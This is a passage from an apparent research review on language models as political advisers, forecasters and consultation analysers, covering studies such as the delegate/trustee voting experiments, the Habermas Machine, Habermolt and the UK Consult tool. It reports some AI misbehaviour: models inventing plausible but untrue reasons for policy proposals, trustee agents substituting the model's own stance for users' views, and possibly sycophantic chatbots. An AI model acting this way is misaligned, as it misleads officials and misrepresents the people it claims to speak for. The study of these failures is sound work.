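Several models' answers matched their training text most closely. The Allen Institute's two OLMo models give the best evidence, because their training text is public. Their answers had correlations of 0.63 and 0.57 with the positions in that text. Most of the eight models had no significant correlation with public opinion. T0, an older model, was an exception and matched the public significantly better than the Court.

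With only 32 cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a weak link with public opinion. Using a language model to score the documents could also have exaggerated the match with the text, if that model interprets ambiguous documents as the tested models do. Still, the result is consistent with the correlation between training text and policy stances that Ceron and colleagues found on eight issues. It also offers little support for the idea that a model with no instructions will match either public opinion or court rulings.

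Aldahoul and colleagues compared three model families before and after the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before it, the models were mostly near the political centre. Afterwards, all three families were close to the average strong Democrat. This result is compatible with the previous finding, although the two seem to disagree about where models' positions come from, because a correlation doesn't change if every answer moves by the same amount. The main training text could determine which rulings a model supports more than others, while later training moves all of its answers to the left.

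### Agents built from lawmakers' records

A government that wants advice to reflect its legislators can also give a model their records instead of using its default stance. Gudiño-Rosero, who also simulated Brazilian voters, built agents to represent members of the Swiss parliament. His data cover 138 lawmakers from six parties. For each one, a language model turned votes, speeches and party documents from 2003 to 2023 into a network linking policies to the lawmaker's position and the people affected. The agent uses this network when it writes about a new proposal.

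He used the agents to write party statements on 12 proposals that went to popular votes between 2024 and 2026. Each agent first stated a position, which had to match how the real lawmaker had voted in parliament. A separate model drafted four short statements for the party, and the agents rated them. The process ran for five rounds, with the best-rated draft and the agents' criticisms from each round going into the next.

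To measure the result, he divided each party into factions that tended to vote together. A statement covers a faction if the faction's agents rate it at least 3.75 out of 5 on average. If a statement covers two of a party's four factions, its coverage is 50%. He compared the statement's coverage with that of the party's own press release on the same proposal.

The generated statements clearly did better on 10 of 12 proposals for the Social Democrats and 9 of 10 for Die Mitte, but on only 7 of 11 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party and 3 of 7 for the small Evangelical People's Party.

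The comparison favours the generated statements, because the same agents criticised the drafts and then graded them, while the press release was not revised using their comments. A party also writes a press release to persuade voters, and may deliberately leave out its internal disagreements. Gudiño-Rosero repeated the test with ratings based on what the lawmakers said in speeches about those proposals. The generated statements' advantage remained for most parties, but fell to 3 of 7 proposals for the centre-right FDP.

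The agents also represented some parties better than others. The agents' ratings of press releases correlated with ratings based on the lawmakers' speeches at 0.68 for the Social Democrats but only 0.22 for the Swiss People's Party. He suggests that conservatives' positions may vary more, or that left-wing speakers more often say directly what they want done. He also can't rule out that the underlying model's training data affected the results.

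These agents could help a minister understand the disagreements within a party before negotiating with it. They don't forecast the party's votes, because the system already had the real votes when it wrote the statements.

### Forecasting whether a bill will pass

Researchers were forecasting the fate of bills before modern language models existed. John Nay, who later argued for learning public values from law, built a system that estimated the probability that each of 68,863 bills in the US Congress would become law (*Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model*, 2016). He trained the system on past Congresses and tested it on the next one, repeating this seven times, so each forecast relied only on training data from earlier Congresses.

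The system estimated each bill's probability of passing from its text and context. It scored each sentence of the text by whether the wording was more typical of past bills that passed or of those that failed. The context included whether the sponsor belonged to the majority party, how many other members supported the bill and when it was introduced.

Only about 4% of the bills became law, so a program that always predicted failure would be right 96% of the time but would never identify a successful bill. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 bills will pass, and a second program selects 32 of them along with 96 that will fail. It classifies 896 bills correctly, or 89.6%, which is less accurate than always predicting failure. But it would be far more useful to a ministry deciding which bills to read, because its list of 128 bills includes four fifths of the future laws, even though three quarters of the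 bills on the list will fail.

Nay therefore evaluated the probabilities themselves. One of his measures is the chance that a randomly chosen bill that passed received a higher probability than a randomly chosen bill that failed. Random guessing would score 0.5. His full system scored 0.85 with the information available when members introduced the bills, and 0.96 with the latest version of each bill.

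The higher figure is less impressive than it looks, since a new version is itself a sign that a bill is moving. About 87% of the bills never got a second version, because they made no progress. Congress may also write the new version shortly before passing the bill. The original text can have little to do with the final law. The bill that became the Affordable Care Act, for example, began as a short measure on housing taxes for members of the armed forces. An official deciding whether to propose something needs the early forecast, which is the weaker one.

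Another measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, counting 1 for a bill that passes and 0 for one that fails. Lower scores are better. A baseline that gave every bill its chamber's past success rate scored 0.035. Nay's system scored 0.029 at introduction, about 17% lower, and 0.021 with the latest versions of the bills.

A forecaster trained on one legislature may be badly wrong about another. *How Predictable is Your State?* (Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle, 2018) reports that American states enact more than 30% of their bills on average. The researchers used over a million state bills to predict which ones would receive floor action. Combining text with context improved accuracy by an average of 18% over simple forecasts for each state. In the rent-cap example, the city might ask the state to repeal its ban on rent limits.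 A model trained mainly on Congress would start with much too low an estimate of the repeal's chances.

Forecasts are even less accurate before there is a bill. In *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law*, Connor and Clauset (2018) studied 170 policies that began in the states, 81 of which later became national. They tried to predict which policies would become national using 40 characteristics, including the type of policy and the wealth and politics of the states that adopted it first. Their best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for always predicting that a policy would stay in the states.

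Once a vote is close, a forecaster can use party loyalty. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, had language models play each of 710 members in 47 important votes from 2024. The prompt described the member, including their country, national party and European political group, and gave the main speeches from the debate without the speakers' names or parties. The model had to vote for, vote against or abstain.

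The best model had a weighted F1 score of 0.793. For each possible answer, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions that were right with the share of real cases it found, and the weighted version averages these scores by how common each answer was. About 77% of the real votes were in favour, so always predicting "for" would score about 0.67 overall, from an F1 of 0.87 on that answer and zero on the others. The model improved on that by about 0.12, which is useful but less than a reader might infer from 0.793 alone.

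The model also predicted the majority position of each political group in 86% of cases. It did best on centrist and centre-left groups and worst on those at the ends of the political spectrum. It almost never predicted that a member would abstain, so it would be unreliable for a vote that depended on how many members of a far-right group abstained.

When they weren't asked to play a member, the two largest models voted for 43 of the 47 proposals. This looks like the opposite of Grok's and Mistral's behaviour in the Swiss test. The difference may be due to the prompts, since about two thirds of the speeches supported the proposal, while the Swiss summaries contained no arguments. To check this, Kreutner and colleagues replaced the speeches with invented ones that took the opposite side. Llama 3 70B's votes in favour fell from 43 to 32, but those of Alibaba's Qwen models didn't change, so the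 speeches explain only some of the support for the proposals.

Officials usually want a reason with a forecast, and a model can give a convincing reason that isn't true. In Lucau and Voicu's test of six models on Romanian proposals, another language model graded how closely the models' reasons matched the official ones, and three of the six averaged more than 4.6 out of 5. The models did well on routine proposals, such as those that put an EU directive into national law. On politically unusual proposals they invented plausible reasons, so an adviser might be least reliable where a minister most needs advice.

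### Testing all three targets at once

None of the studies above scores one model against stated preferences, likely outcomes and enacted law on the same proposals. Aldahoul and colleagues cover voters, legislators and judges but use different questions for each. Xu and colleagues have a survey and a ruling for every case, but no measure of what a legislature would adopt.

Gilens's 1,779 proposals already come with data on public opinion and outcomes, so a researcher could start there and add the law. It is hard to decide which answer the law supports, however. If the law is treated only as a limit, most federal proposals are permitted. Treating it as a full record of what the public wants would count against every change, so a model that always answered "no" would match the law perfectly and the outcome 67% of the time, without using any information about either. The most informative approach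 would be to have lawyers infer an answer from related statutes, though they would sometimes disagree.

The targets would also have to conflict on the proposals. If public opinion and outcomes agree on 60 of 100 proposals, a model that follows opinion perfectly will predict 60% of outcomes correctly even if it has no ability to forecast. Only its answers on the other 40 can show which target it follows.

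The proposals Gilens studied date from 1981 to 2002, so a current model's training data probably includes many of the results. A convincing test would need to use new proposals and record the model's answers before the government decides.

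## Experiments that give a model a chosen way of representing people

Some researchers choose a way of representing people, build it into a prompt or a whole system, and measure what changes. Most of the models that other researchers compared with bills, rulings and comments had no instructions about whom to represent.

### Delegates and trustees voting for the same people

Fulay and colleagues had four models vote on behalf of 100 invented Americans, once as delegates and once as trustees. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had written the Americans' biographies. The models voted on ten contested policies, such as universal health care, and five on which experts largely agree, such as keeping fluoride in drinking water. Each policy appeared in two opposite wordings.

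For a delegate's vote, the model read a biography and predicted how that person would vote.

For a trustee's vote, the model instead estimated how well off the person would be, from 0 to 100, if the policy passed and if it failed. It did this for each of six consecutive five-year periods. A formula then combined the six scores:

U(α) = *u*₀ + α*u*₁ + α²*u*₂ + α³*u*₃ + α⁴*u*₄ + α⁵*u*₅

Here *u*₀ is the score for the first five years, *u*₁ the score for the next five, and so on. The researchers set α between 0 and 1. When α is 1, every period counts equally, and when it is 0.5, each period counts half as much as the one before. The trustee votes yes if U is higher with the policy than without it.

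Suppose a model expects the rent cap to help a tenant at first but to reduce building, so that she later struggles to find a home. Its scores, invented here, might be:

| Years from now | 0–5 | 5–10 | 10–15 | 15–20 | 20–25 | 25–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap passes | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| Cap fails | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 |

With α at 0.5, the totals are 140 with the cap and 107 without it, so the trustee votes yes. With α at 0.9, the totals are 281 and 286, so it votes no. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so whoever sets α decides the vote. The forecasts also affect the vote, and a tenant who doubts that the cap would reduce building has no say in them.

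A second version of the trustee used only two scores for each outcome, one short-term and one long-term, and combined them as α*u*(short) + (1 − α)*u*(long). A high α favours the short term here, whereas it favoured the long term in the first version. One biography described Maria, a Republican who looks after her elderly parents. Claude scored universal health care at 55 for her in the short term and 70 in the long term, and its absence at 75 and 50. The trustee therefore votes yes whenever the long term gets more than half the weight. As a delegate, Claude predicted that Maria would vote no because of her party and her belief in individual responsibility.

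### Towards the experts or towards the model

On the contested policies, trustees that gave most weight to the long term agreed more often with the model's default stance than delegates did:

| Model | Delegate votes matching the default | Trustee votes matching the default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

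Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. On the other five policies, the trustees of every model except GPT-4o mini moved closer to expert opinion. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%.

Most of the change came from Republican and low-income profiles. On contested policies, the share of votes matching the default rose from 19% for delegate votes to 62% for trustee votes among Republican profiles, and fell from 92% to 86% among Democratic ones. It rose from 54% to 76% for profiles earning under $50,000 and from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000.

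Fulay and colleagues conclude that trustees make better-informed but more biased decisions. The evidence that the decisions are better informed is weak, because the models' default stances matched the experts' position in 39 of 40 cases on the consensus policies. A trustee that simply moved towards its default would produce both results. To distinguish better-informed decisions from a shift towards the default, researchers would need to test policies on which the model's default is wrong.

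Some of the movement also comes from a tendency to say yes. As a trustee, GPT-4o mini voted yes on raising tariffs for 97% of the profiles and, when the wording was reversed, yes on keeping tariffs low for all of them. The effect was smaller for immigration. The pro-immigration side gained 33 points under the trustee when the proposal was to increase immigration, but only about 18 when the proposal was to reduce it. If a greater readiness to say yes raised the first figure and lowered the second by the same amount, it accounts for roughly 8 of the 33 points.

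A more charitable explanation for the low-income profiles is that the trustee prompts asked what would benefit the person, and a poor person does stand to gain from a universal pension or free housing. A model could support these policies without any political lean if it considered the person's finances and ignored matters of principle. This explanation fits sex education less well, because three of the four models, acting as trustees, supported mandatory lessons for every profile. This trustee role is also narrower than Burke's idea of a representative, who should consider the good of the whole nation.

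The experiment's largest limitation is that it involved no real people, so nobody can check whether Maria would have voted no or whether she would be better off with universal health care. The four models are also out of date, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with newer ones or with real voters.

*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) reports a related test on real voters, which found a lean in a different direction. A language model chose a party for each person in a German sample. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of them, while a method that matches voters to parties using experts' ratings of the parties' positions recommended it to 20%. Only 15% said they had voted for the AfD. The model hardly ever recommended Die Linke, a left-wing party.

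### Group statements that members rank and criticise

A model acting as a trustee relies on its own judgement of what is good for people. An adviser can instead try to represent considered opinion, meaning what people want after thinking about a question and hearing other views. Fishkin's deliberative polls measure this, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried using models for some of the work.

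Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested a Google DeepMind system called the Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). British adults in groups of about five each wrote a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted many statements for the group, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system then used these predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election, under a rule that stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote.

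Members ranked the leading statements, wrote criticisms of the winner and then ranked revised versions. They usually preferred the revised version, and a further experiment showed that this was because of the criticisms and not just the extra effort.

In 75 groups, one participant also acted as a mediator. Members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had training and the promise of a bonus, but they weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the system would beat a good professional. The system's practical advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds.

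The researchers also measured agreement, defined as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question. A group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average after the discussions, and in one set of groups, the unanimous share rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement didn't rise in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions.

Groups can reach agreement by giving a minority's views too little weight. In this study, minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Even so, people's own views moved towards the majority more often than away from it, with the majority growing in about 30% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%.

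A representative sample of 200 people later used the system in three weekly sessions. Support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. An official who reported only the initial 39% would miss that a majority supported easier asylum after the sessions. But the participants heard no experts, and the system doesn't check facts. If everyone in a group believes something false, the group's statement may repeat it.

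*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation, because Habermas didn't think discussion should be steered towards agreement. Tessler and Bakker's team had partly anticipated this objection, suggesting that people may endorse a statement because it describes a disagreement fairly. Such a statement would help an official who needs to know what the dispute is about.

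The objection is stronger for large groups. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that maximising endorsement among thousands of people could produce short, bland statements. They propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, combining the statements ten at a time, and then combining the ten results into one. Residents could read the statements at every stage and see at which stage their point was lost. The team hasn't yet shown that this works.

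### Policies that no group strongly opposes

Another design produces a policy instead of a statement. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) wrote guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines and wars. For each topic, 200 to 300 Americans, chosen to resemble the population, learned about the issue online, answered open questions and voted on each other's answers. No participant could read every answer, so a model predicted the votes they didn't cast.

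The researchers then scored each answer by its support in the group that liked it least:

*b*ᵢ = min(*a*ᵢ₁, *a*ᵢ₂, …, *a*ᵢₙ)

where *a*ᵢⱼ is the share of group *j* that agrees with answer *i*. GPT-4 turned the highest-scoring answers into 30 or 40 clauses, and the organisers kept between 7 and 15. Experts revised the draft, a second public dialogue criticised it, and about 1,000 people voted on the final version. A full run took two weeks and cost around $10,000.

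Experts could change the substance as well as the wording. The first medical draft mentioned "trusted sources" without defining them. After a doctor complained, the organisers added a ranking that put medical societies' guidelines first and doctors' personal opinions last.

The final guidelines had 75% to 81% support overall, and at least 70% in every age, gender, religious, racial, education and party group. That much support is impressive for vaccines, but it is hard to interpret without a rival policy for comparison. Most people would probably support the clause barring AI assistants from producing misinformation about conflicts, whoever had written it.

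If residents were grouped by income, the rent cap would score only 30% under this scoring rule, because only 30% of the top fifth support it. A requirement for longer notice of rent increases, with 55% support in both groups, would score 55% and win, although fewer residents want it. The scoring protects small groups from majorities, but here it would let the richest fifth keep the cap out of the draft. The people who choose the groups therefore decide who gets this protection. Konya and colleagues used religion, race and party among their groups, but not income.

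They acknowledge that the organisers make many such decisions and that the method gives no answer when there is no consensus but a government must still decide. They developed the method under a 2023 OpenAI programme that funded ten teams to design public participation in AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed the programme in *Bringing AI participation down to scale* and found that the projects shared several mostly unstated assumptions. They encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

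### Comparing a chatbot's influence with deliberation

A chatbot could answer many more questions than the experts at a deliberative poll, but it might also persuade people of its own views. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose judging a chatbot's influence by whether it changes people's opinions the way a deliberative poll does.

The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Then 4,088 Americans gave their views on some of the proposals, talked to one of six models, and gave their views again. A quarter of the participants, the control group, talked about travel instead. The researchers compared the average change on each proposal with the change in the original poll, but nobody combined the views or wrote a policy.

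Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after conversations with the models. The control group showed no such pattern, so discussing the issue caused it, not just using a chatbot. The six models had very similar effects, although participants enjoyed some much more than others.

The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the polls, but didn't narrow after the chatbot conversations. Views overall became slightly more spread out. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more than a political opponent would, but didn't test this.

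A match in direction also doesn't mean that people changed their minds for the same reasons. If deliberation happened to move people towards positions that models already favour, a model would score well by arguing for its default stance. The same difficulty arises with the trustees. The most informative proposals would be those where a poll moved opinion away from the models' default. Half of the twelve topics concerned chatbots, so the test is less relevant to housing or tax. The researchers advise developers not to train models to score well on the test, partly because a model might sometimes inform people better than the poll did.

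### Speaking for people who aren't there

Deliberation leaves out the views of people who are absent unless somebody speaks for them. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) built a tool that processed a discussion, generated three fictional people whom the decision might affect, and listed objections each might raise. They tried it in a student assembly on making a campus more sustainable. The 19 students had volunteered, so most already cared about the environment.

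Students read objections from invented personas, which had no vote, and decided whether to act on them. Several personas owned small businesses near the campus, and two groups later recommended questions for the expert panel about what green policies would cost such businesses. Students rated the tool highly for raising missing views but found its ready-made questions less useful because many were too general. They also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them, but the study had no control group, and they had spent the day in other discussions that could also have increased their empathy.

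One student worried that the tool could become a poor substitute for inviting a wider range of people. The personas included the university's maintenance staff, who worked on the same campus and could have been asked. The tool seems low-risk if organisers use it only to find out who is missing, since a bad suggestion wastes a few minutes of discussion, but they may then feel less need to invite the people themselves.

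Agents that represent real, named people avoid part of this problem, because those people can say whether the agent represented them accurately. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* tested such agents with 746 Americans. Each agent interviewed the person it represented, then joined four other agents in dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities. A separate model wrote the final allocation.

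Participants also tried two alternatives. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single model interviewed them and decided alone. The researchers report, based on one questionnaire, that agents recovered 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single model and taking part directly. The effect sizes they give for two other measures imply about 58% when people compared the three processes side by side and 40% for ratings made during the process. The other views in all three processes came from AI personas, so the study can't show how agents compare with a meeting of people. Participants were evenly divided when asked about that comparison.

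Satisfaction is also different from influence, which the researchers measured in 5,947 discussions between agents for simulated people. If a person wants to spend shares *p*ᵢ of the budget and the group decides on *g*ᵢ, the similarity is

100 − ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ|

Someone who wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 but gets 30, 30, 20 and 20 scores 100 − ½(10 + 10) = 90.

People got closer to what they wanted if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact numbers. Exaggerating those numbers helped less than stating them honestly. Speaking later helped, and so did using Claude Opus 5 as the underlying model. Arguing from logic or from personal stories made no clear difference. Everyone therefore has a reason to make their agent talkative and stubborn, and people who know this will gain at the expense of those who don't. The researchers suggest limiting how often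 each agent may speak, but they haven't tested this. A government could also give everyone the same model and fix the length of messages.

When the task was to write a policy in words, the agents instead agreed too readily. In 1,000 discussions, every group reached agreement at the earliest possible moment. The researchers switched to budgets because money for one priority has to come from another. A ministry that asked agents to agree on "principles for fair housing" would probably get a quick and nearly useless consensus, and would learn more by asking them to divide a housing budget.

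### Whether anyone corrects the agent

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studied a public website where agents join discussions while their users are away. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and later writes opinions from those notes without asking again. Agents also propose and rank statements for the group, and the winning statement becomes the group's position. Users can edit everything their agents write.

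Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike in meaning than those based on an interview about the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 compared with 0.649, where 1 is identical. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. This suggests that the model's default stance was replacing the users' views. However, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who agree to an interview may hold more unusual views.

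The team also compared ten ways of producing a group statement. Their method did best at representing the agents' opinions, but it scored only 1.5 to 2.2 out of 5 for giving a policymaker something definite to act on. A single model told to be specific scored 2.9 to 3.9. The team concludes that a statement can't be both highly representative and highly specific. But the judges were two language models, and their verdicts on the specific statements differed. One chose them over a plain summary in 26% of clear cases and the other in 87%. The trade-off may therefore be much smaller than it looks, and asking the users would have been a better test.

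Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site ever revised an opinion. Each week the site emails users about the action most likely to have misrepresented them, but few respond. A correction changes what the agent writes in future, but not its earlier opinions on similar topics. Low and colleagues can't tell from the site's records whether the other 83 users were content or never looked. A council that received opinions from such agents could find out by telephoning a random sample of the people they represent and asking them the same questions.

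## Government use of AI in consultation and drafting

Governments already use language models to sort consultation responses, and a few have started using them to draft rules or choose rules to repeal. Official documents seldom specify whether these systems should represent public opinion, likely outcomes or enacted law. But a system's instructions and tests still favour one target, which in consultation work is usually respondents' stated preferences.

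### How Consult sorts responses

The best-documented system is Consult, which the Incubator for AI, a UK government team, built to analyse public consultations. According to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), the government runs around 600 consultations a year and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Officials normally read a sample, agree on a list of themes, and then go through every response marking which themes it contains. Many departments pay contractors to do this, at up to £100,000 per consultation according to DSIT's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. (DSIT is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which includes the incubator.)

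DSIT's *Consult*, an official record published in May 2025, sets out how the tool handles each question. At that time it used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

1. The model adds background to the question so that it makes sense on its own.
2. It labels each written answer as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
3. It reads the answers in batches, using those labels to group them, and lists the themes in each batch.
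4. It merges similar themes into one shorter list.
5. It rewords any theme that takes a side.
6. It returns to each response, marks the themes that apply and gives a reason.

Officials edit the list of themes before the last step, and afterwards they can correct the themes marked on any response.

The fifth step makes a summary look fair but removes information. In a consultation on the rent cap, "landlords will sell up, which would be a disaster" and "landlords will sell up, and good riddance" would both become something like "landlords leaving the market". A reader then needs the label from the second step to tell them apart. In an early test, the model's labels matched those of a senior policy adviser about 85% of the time, about as often as other officials' labels did. If every mismatch put a response on the wrong side, at the same rate for supporters and opponents, 62% support for the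 cap would appear as about 58% (0.62 × 85% + 0.38 × 15%).

This design suggests a focus on stated preferences. The model has no instructions to consider what Parliament would pass or what the law allows, and according to DSIT's record, it makes no policy decisions.

### What the evaluations measured

The largest evaluation used a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on reforming health and disability benefits. In it, 125 people checked the themes Consult had assigned to 87,738 answers to 17 questions. Two reviewers independently checked each of the first 17,000 answers, and then a single reviewer checked each of the remaining 70,738.

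The incubator scored agreement with F1, the measure that Kreutner and colleagues used for predicted votes. If Consult marks theme A and a reviewer marks A and C, everything Consult marked was right, but it missed half of the reviewer's themes. F1 is then 2 / (1/1 + 1/0.5), or 0.67.

| Comparison | Identical themes | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Consult and one reviewer | 73% | 0.816 |
| Two reviewers | 65% | 0.710 |

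The incubator overstates its result when it concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process because Consult agreed with reviewers more than they agreed with each other. The reviewers saw the themes Consult had chosen and changed the ones they disagreed with, and two people who edit the same draft often end up closer to the draft than to each other. Suppose Consult marks only theme A, one reviewer adds B and the other adds C. Each reviewer has an F1 of 0.67 with Consult but only 0.5 with the other reviewer, even though both thought Consult had missed a theme.

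Reviewers may also accept a suggested theme they wouldn't have chosen themselves, especially when working fast. Half the checks took 19 seconds or less.

DSIT's early test was smaller but addressed a better question. Two policy advisers labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior adviser supplied the answers that counted as correct. Consult chose exactly the same themes as the senior adviser for 62% of responses, compared with 70% to 73% for the two policy advisers. This measure gives no credit for partly correct answers, and the tool may have improved since. Consult took three minutes where a person took six hours, and it didn't skip responses or put labels in the wrong place, as the advisers did about 2.5% of the time.

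A further result suggests that the scores depend heavily on how people check the responses. The incubator separately evaluated responses that the benefits consultation received through a campaign website. When two reviewers checked each response, Consult's F1 against them was about 0.46 and 0.42, slightly below the 0.48 between the two reviewers. When a single reviewer checked further responses, Consult's F1 rose to about 0.86. The evaluation describes this as a marked improvement in performance but doesn't explain it. A better list of themes might account for part of the rise, since policy experts gave feedback on the themes between the two phases of the main evaluation. Less thorough reviewing might also account for part of it.

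More reassuringly, reviewers judged that only 4.5% of answers made a point missing from the list of themes. The rate was almost identical for people who reported a disability or health condition (4.41%) and people who didn't (4.39%), which matters in a consultation about disability benefits. Consult's errors were mostly omissions, with reviewers adding 19,047 themes to responses and removing 6,498.

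These scores don't measure what ministers did with the responses, and even a perfect summary of the consultation would not have predicted two of the government's decisions. The government introduced its benefits bill on 18 June 2025, twelve days before the consultation closed. On 1 July, after a revolt by its own MPs, it dropped a plan to tighten eligibility for the main disability payment.

Consult was first used live on a Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, where DSIT reported an F1 score of 0.76. Reviewers left the themes unchanged for 60% of responses and made most of their changes to a few difficult themes. As of September 2026, DSIT was still testing the tool on a small number of live consultations, had closed it to new ones, and planned a wider release in 2027. The Department for Transport, which runs around 55 consultations a year, has built a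 separate tool with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. The department first researched what the public thought of using AI for this work.

### One comment against a thousand

Consult's evaluation also tested whether reviewers' corrections changed the ranking of themes, on the reasoning that officials care more about which themes are common than about exact counts. Themes moved by half a place on average. The test left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses to a question, because small changes in the counts of rare themes can produce misleadingly large changes in rank.

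This is sensible if the aim is to learn what most respondents think, but American notice and comment is not a vote. An agency must answer a comment that makes a significant argument, however few people make it, and a court can strike down a rule because the agency ignored one good objection. At least seven US agencies report using tools to process comments. These tools can safely group near-identical letters from a campaign, since a thousand copies of an argument need only one answer, but ranking the remaining comments by how common they are would be a mistake.

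Suppose a city receives 3,000 comments on its rent cap, and one, from a housing lawyer, cites the state statute that forbids the cap. An adviser built to report stated preferences could reasonably leave out a point raised only once, while one built to represent enacted law would put it first.

British officials can't rely only on how often a view appears either, because English courts expect public bodies to consider consultation responses conscientiously. In its record, DSIT lists as a risk that it is still unsettled how to use AI while making sure somebody properly reads and considers every response. A dashboard that lets officials open each original response helps only if they open the unusual ones.

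Canada's innovation department used language models to help analyse more than 11,000 responses to its October 2025 consultation on a national AI strategy. Some respondents were presumably commenting on the companies that make such models, so they might reasonably ask whether the analysis treated criticism of those companies fairly. The department could check this by adapting the incubator's test for disabled respondents. Reviewers would compare how often they had to correct the themes for responses that criticised AI companies and for those that praised them.

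### Faithful summaries of unrepresentative groups

People choose whether to respond to a consultation, so even a flawless summary of the responses doesn't measure public opinion. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) compares respondents with the population. People aged 35 to 54 made up about 48% of individual respondents but 26% of the population, and people aged 75 or over made up 2.4% of respondents but 8.7% of the population. Although much of the consultation was about children, only about 1% of respondents were aged 13 to 17.

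A department can correct for age by giving more weight to responses from under-represented groups. Strength of feeling also affects who responds, and is much harder to correct for. Suppose that 62% of households favour the rent cap but that opponents are three times as likely to respond. Supporters will then send 62 / (62 + 3 × 38), or 35%, of the responses. Even if Consult marked every response perfectly, the council would still read that nearly two thirds of respondents oppose a policy that most households favour.

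A consultation is better for learning people's reasons than for measuring how many support a policy. The vaping consultation had 27 boxes for written comments, and 148 organisations and professionals attached evidence. Respondents explained, for instance, that some smokers use disposable vapes to quit, and that the devices are hard to recycle. A poll that asked only whether people favoured restrictions would have missed both points. To measure support, the council needs a representative survey, which could be as small as the 500 interviews in the earlier example.

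### Minority views in summaries

Consult attaches themes to individual responses, so an official can find the responses behind any theme. A model that condenses many responses directly into a few paragraphs leaves no such record. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested what these summaries leave out.

The researchers asked 3,000 Americans for a written opinion, 300 on each of ten questions, and had 18 models summarise between 10 and 300 of the opinions at a time. Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinions and rated summaries, partly on how well each one represented what they had written. The researchers then trained a small model on these ratings and used it to score the remaining summaries. Its scores correlated at about 0.48 with people's ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model they tried. This is a clear improvement, but the scores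 are still a rather rough guide to how people would rate a summary.

To study minority views, researchers collected 1,000 more opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. They also asked everyone who wrote one whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summary represented the people who said yes less well than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs (about 0.6 points on the five-point scale people had used for their ratings) and about 0.02 on AI. When the researchers split the opinions at random, the gap almost vanished (0.001 to 0.002), so the size of the groups doesn't explain it.

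They also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, regardless of the writer's stance. One person argued that tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race. Another used AI to help brew kombucha. Most models also represented these opinions less well, with average gaps of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. The two kinds of minority overlapped by less than 10%.

Some of this omission is reasonable, since a two-page summary of 1,000 opinions about AI shouldn't include remarks about kombucha. Leaving out people who felt out of step is more troubling, because many of them were uncertain. One wrote that they couldn't tell whether tariffs would help or harm, and that more data was needed. If a summary omits people like that, an official will see a public divided into two confident camps and won't learn that some people were waiting for better evidence.

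The study grouped people by whether they felt unusual, not by how many others agreed with them, so it doesn't show how models treat a large minority, such as the 38% who oppose the rent cap. The models' scores rose until they had about 100 opinions and then levelled off, so an official wouldn't get a much better summary by supplying more.

### Speakers in the middle of a debate

A contribution's position can also affect whether a summary includes it. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, which contained 1,242 speeches.

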